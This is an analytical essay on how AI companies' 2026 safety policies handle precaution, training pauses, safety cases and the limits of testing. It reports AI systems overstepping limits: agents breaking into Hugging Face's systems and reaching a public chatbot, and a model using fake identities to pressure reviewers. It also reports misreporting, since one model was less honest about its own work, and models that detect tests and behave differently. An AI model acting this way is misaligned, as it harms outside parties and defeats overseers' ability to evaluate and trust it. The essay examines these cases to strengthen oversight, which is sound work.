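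METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, notes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the policies set conditions for halting development and deployment when a company's protections aren't good enough. But a condition that depends on a test result has no effect if the test misses the danger. One way to fix this is to act when a company can't rule out a dangerous ability, without waiting until it finds one.

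### Precaution without a pause

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards that its policy reserved for models that could substantially help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that the model could do so, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for its earlier models. It therefore presumed that the model was dangerous when choosing safeguards. Anthropic made this judgement itself, and it didn't hold the model back, because the safeguards were ready.

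OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two main levels of capability. A High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and a Critical capability could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High system. For a Critical system, it must also have them during development. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, but the company's management decides.

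In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, again as a precaution. In both cases the company set the rating itself and released the product with extra safeguards.

These ratings are a kind of "default unsafe" rule, and they address part of the 2023 criticism, because weak evidence led to more protection. But like the first version of SB 1047, they add duties without stopping a release. A company will presume danger much more readily if that means adding a filter and doing some security work than if it means losing a year of sales.

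Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A burden of proof is supposed to mean that a developer stops if it can't show its safeguards are adequate. Anthropic still judged its own safeguards under the new policy, but failing to show that they were adequate no longer determined whether it would stop.

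OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. The Decoder reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as the overall level of risk doesn't rise. A reasonable argument for this is that if a careless rival is about to release the same thing, a careful company may lose a great deal by stopping and protect hardly anyone. But these exceptions apply when competition is close, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

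### Four weeks in August

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown faults in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements.

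Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for doing tasks well. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. The company therefore stopped some training because it lacked evidence, despite strong commercial reasons to continue.

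By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, based on tests described in its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had a perfect score on a public test of whether a model can exploit known software faults, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. The company therefore built a new test from 20 more recent faults. While taking it, Astra found and used two faults that were not part of the test. Danger is usually easier to demonstrate than safety, because one success like this shows that a model has an ability, while a failure might only mean that the testers asked in the wrong way.

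In the same post, OpenAI said it believed its safeguards were good enough for release. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities. The company planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model too, but OpenAI made the decision to release it.

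In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its rules on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, someone who made ten independent attempts would still have about a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one forbidden answer. OpenAI has other layers of protection, so this isn't the chance of a successful attack. But a reader can't judge a system from one high percentage without the rest of the safety argument.

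### Safety cases before training

In September, OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models, after one of its agents reached a public chatbot during a training task. A few days later it scrapped the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, since users wouldn't have liked the model. That makes it hard to tell whether OpenAI cancelled the release because of a safety rule, because the product wasn't good enough, or both.

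On 28 September OpenAI went further. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and admitted it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power stations.

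Of all the companies' proposals up to then, this came closest to Miles's rule. It makes waiting the default for a training run, and it applies before there is a finished model to release. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the internal use or public release of a model. A run would need approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, who all work for the company that wants it to continue. Mulloy was in a similar position when he waived his own launch constraint.

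Mowshowitz wanted more people to have a veto, including the board and members of the technical staff. He thought OpenAI's list would be a great improvement if the company did everything on it, but not a sufficient safety case for a very advanced system. He also quoted Sean Heelan, a security researcher, who thought OpenAI had the default backwards. In Heelan's view, the company assumed that its training had to take place and then tried to minimise incidents. He thought it should train only if it could guarantee that it wouldn't interfere with other people's systems, and that the laboratory should deal with any difficulty this caused for training.

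Heelan's standard is strict, since few industries can guarantee that they will never harm an outsider. Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could easily afford to pay for it and did, but he thought the case was very different if the damage might be unlimited.

### The proposals of November

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, extends the idea to later stages. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

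On 30 November OpenAI asked for similar rules across the industry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. It also quotes Altman and Brockman saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

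One weakness of OpenAI's proposed limits for superintelligence is that they would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, says OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity scores and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing a limit. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published scores because they come from its internal code. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

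On the same day, Amodei said Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and for longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had withdrawn its general promise to pause nine months earlier. Amodei also wanted the law to block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, but he still thought that stopping AI development altogether was neither possible nor desirable.

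In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he believes the size of the risk from AI depends on how carefully people build and govern it, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. This is surely true of some risks, since a company can choose whether to test a model properly. But it doesn't show that anyone knows how to make the risk from a much more capable system small. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his view without arguing for it. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones, but doubts that good management will be enough for superintelligence.

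### Models that know they are being tested

All of these rules assume that a developer can collect good evidence. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test is the most direct threat to that assumption. Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024 that AI systems could sometimes do this, and that experts expected later systems to do it better.

Suppose a model breaks the rules in 10 per cent of real tasks, but recognises 95 per cent of tests and behaves well in those. Testers would see it break the rules in only 0.5 per cent of tests and would underestimate the problem by a factor of 20. More tests of the same kind would make them more confident of the wrong figure.

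In its September guidelines, OpenAI says developers should track whether models recognise tests and should set limits that block a run. This is sensible, but it requires a reliable way to detect that recognition. Developers could also make their tests more realistic, or look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test. Looking inside the model would probably be more useful, because it could reveal a problem even if the model's answers were perfect. But it depends on the tools that Wasil and colleagues wanted to check with their 100 models.

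Statistics also limit what testing can show. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 such tests without a failure, and all of them would have to resemble real use. A developer that wants to claim several nines of reliability therefore needs some understanding of why the model behaves well.

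### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software faults when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, which OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI says Astra wasn't involved.

OpenAI set up the evaluation to learn about danger, but running it caused damage, much as the Apollo 1 fire broke out during a routine check. In safety-case terms, the company's assumption about the setting was false, because the agents could reach systems outside the test. Since the damage happened during testing, a check before public release would have come too late to prevent it.

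OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products used at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. That may be right, but safeguards can protect only where a company uses them. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring hadn't covered every training run and evaluation in which models used tools. Evidence that a product is safe for customers is therefore weak evidence that the same model is safe inside the company.

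OpenAI then built a new test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when it couldn't solve the problem it was given. With the usual safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. The difference suggests that OpenAI had learned how to train a model that respects limits.

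The test is weaker evidence about what Astra would do elsewhere. It imitated one famous incident, which Astra's developers had good reason to train against, and Astra might have recognised it as a test. The next model in the series is another reason for caution. On 1 September OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. By the end of the month it had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because that model had become worse at staying within its instructions. OpenAI's tests caught the problem, which counts in their favour, but Astra's good behaviour evidently didn't carry over to its successor.

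### What outsiders can check

An obvious remedy is to have outsiders run the tests. Outside testers have already found important problems. According to an article republished by U.S. Rep. Lieu's office, the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake online identities and used them to try to pressure people into approving malicious changes to shared software.

A small team of testers has limited time and imagination. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version of OpenAI's rules, warns that no small team, however skilled, can bring out everything a model can do in the way that the whole internet will after release. This applies equally to a company's own staff. Because testers have to extrapolate, companies should leave a safety margin by setting their thresholds well below the point of real danger. The argument for a margin is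 strong, but nobody knows how wide it should be when the next model may be much more capable.

Outside evaluators also depend on the access companies give them. Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its employees. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI. No outsider could have worked that out from the finished products. Amodei now wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" inside AI companies. But as long as a company chooses its own reviewers and can ignore their advice, it still decides whether the evidence is good enough.

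Mowshowitz reported in September that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a standards body by early 2027. OpenAI has also proposed international standards. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes its position that nobody should pursue AI that improves itself without human involvement "unless and until it can be done safely", which is close to Miles's argument. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* adds that the proposed standards wouldn't automatically lead to licences, compulsory reviews before release or a need for official approval. A developer could therefore accept the principle and still judge for itself whether it had met it.

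### Engineering without a specification

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, questions whether the methods of high-reliability engineering can work without a specification, a precise statement of what a system is supposed to do and under what conditions. NASA's engineers could say when each stage of the Saturn V should stop burning, so they could tell whether a test had gone well. A company that builds a general-purpose AI wants it to handle tasks nobody has thought of yet, so nobody can write down the right behaviour for all of them.

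A developer can respond by specifying only what must not happen, as in Clymer and colleagues' second step, where the company lists unacceptable outcomes. An aircraft engineer also works partly from such a list, without needing to know where every passenger is going. But the list protects people only from dangers that somebody has thought of. Mowshowitz had the same worry about OpenAI's guidelines, under which developers are asked to list the remaining risks.

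Some items on the list are also hard to define. "The model must not leave the company's servers" is fairly clear, but "The model must not gain too much influence over people" isn't, because a helpful adviser routinely influences people. Engineers could turn a vague aim like this into a measurable target, but the model might then meet the target without achieving the aim. Reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what its developers wanted, is a small version of this problem.

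Careful engineering practices such as keeping good records, investigating every failure and letting staff object would have helped with most of the incidents of 2026. But Byrnes's question suggests that a developer could follow all of these practices and still not know whether a superintelligence was safe, because they were designed for machines whose purpose somebody could write down.

### Enough evidence for a limited use

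The best reply is that a safety case only has to show that a system is safe for a particular use. Feakins and colleagues define a safety case for a given context, and Clymer and colleagues include a fixed period after which the developer has to make its case again. A hospital could use a modest model to summarise letters for a year, with a doctor checking each summary. The developer can write a useful specification for that job and collect thousands of realistic examples. If the model is also too weak to help with a weapon or an attack, an inability argument covers the worst outcomes, and it doesn't matter much whether the model recognises when it is being tested.

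This reply works for many products that people buy. It also lets a developer widen a system's use gradually, with new evidence each time, as drug companies do when they seek approval for a drug to treat another disease. OpenAI's decision to give only a small group access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities follows the same approach, even if the company alone decided that the evidence was sufficient.

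The reply is weaker for a model that could do great harm outside its permitted use. Unlike a drug, a capable agent can choose to go beyond its task, and the July evaluation was itself supposed to be a limited use. A safety case for a narrow purpose therefore needs evidence that the system will keep to that purpose. This evidence is very easy to provide for a weak model, but it may be the hardest part of the case for the most capable models.
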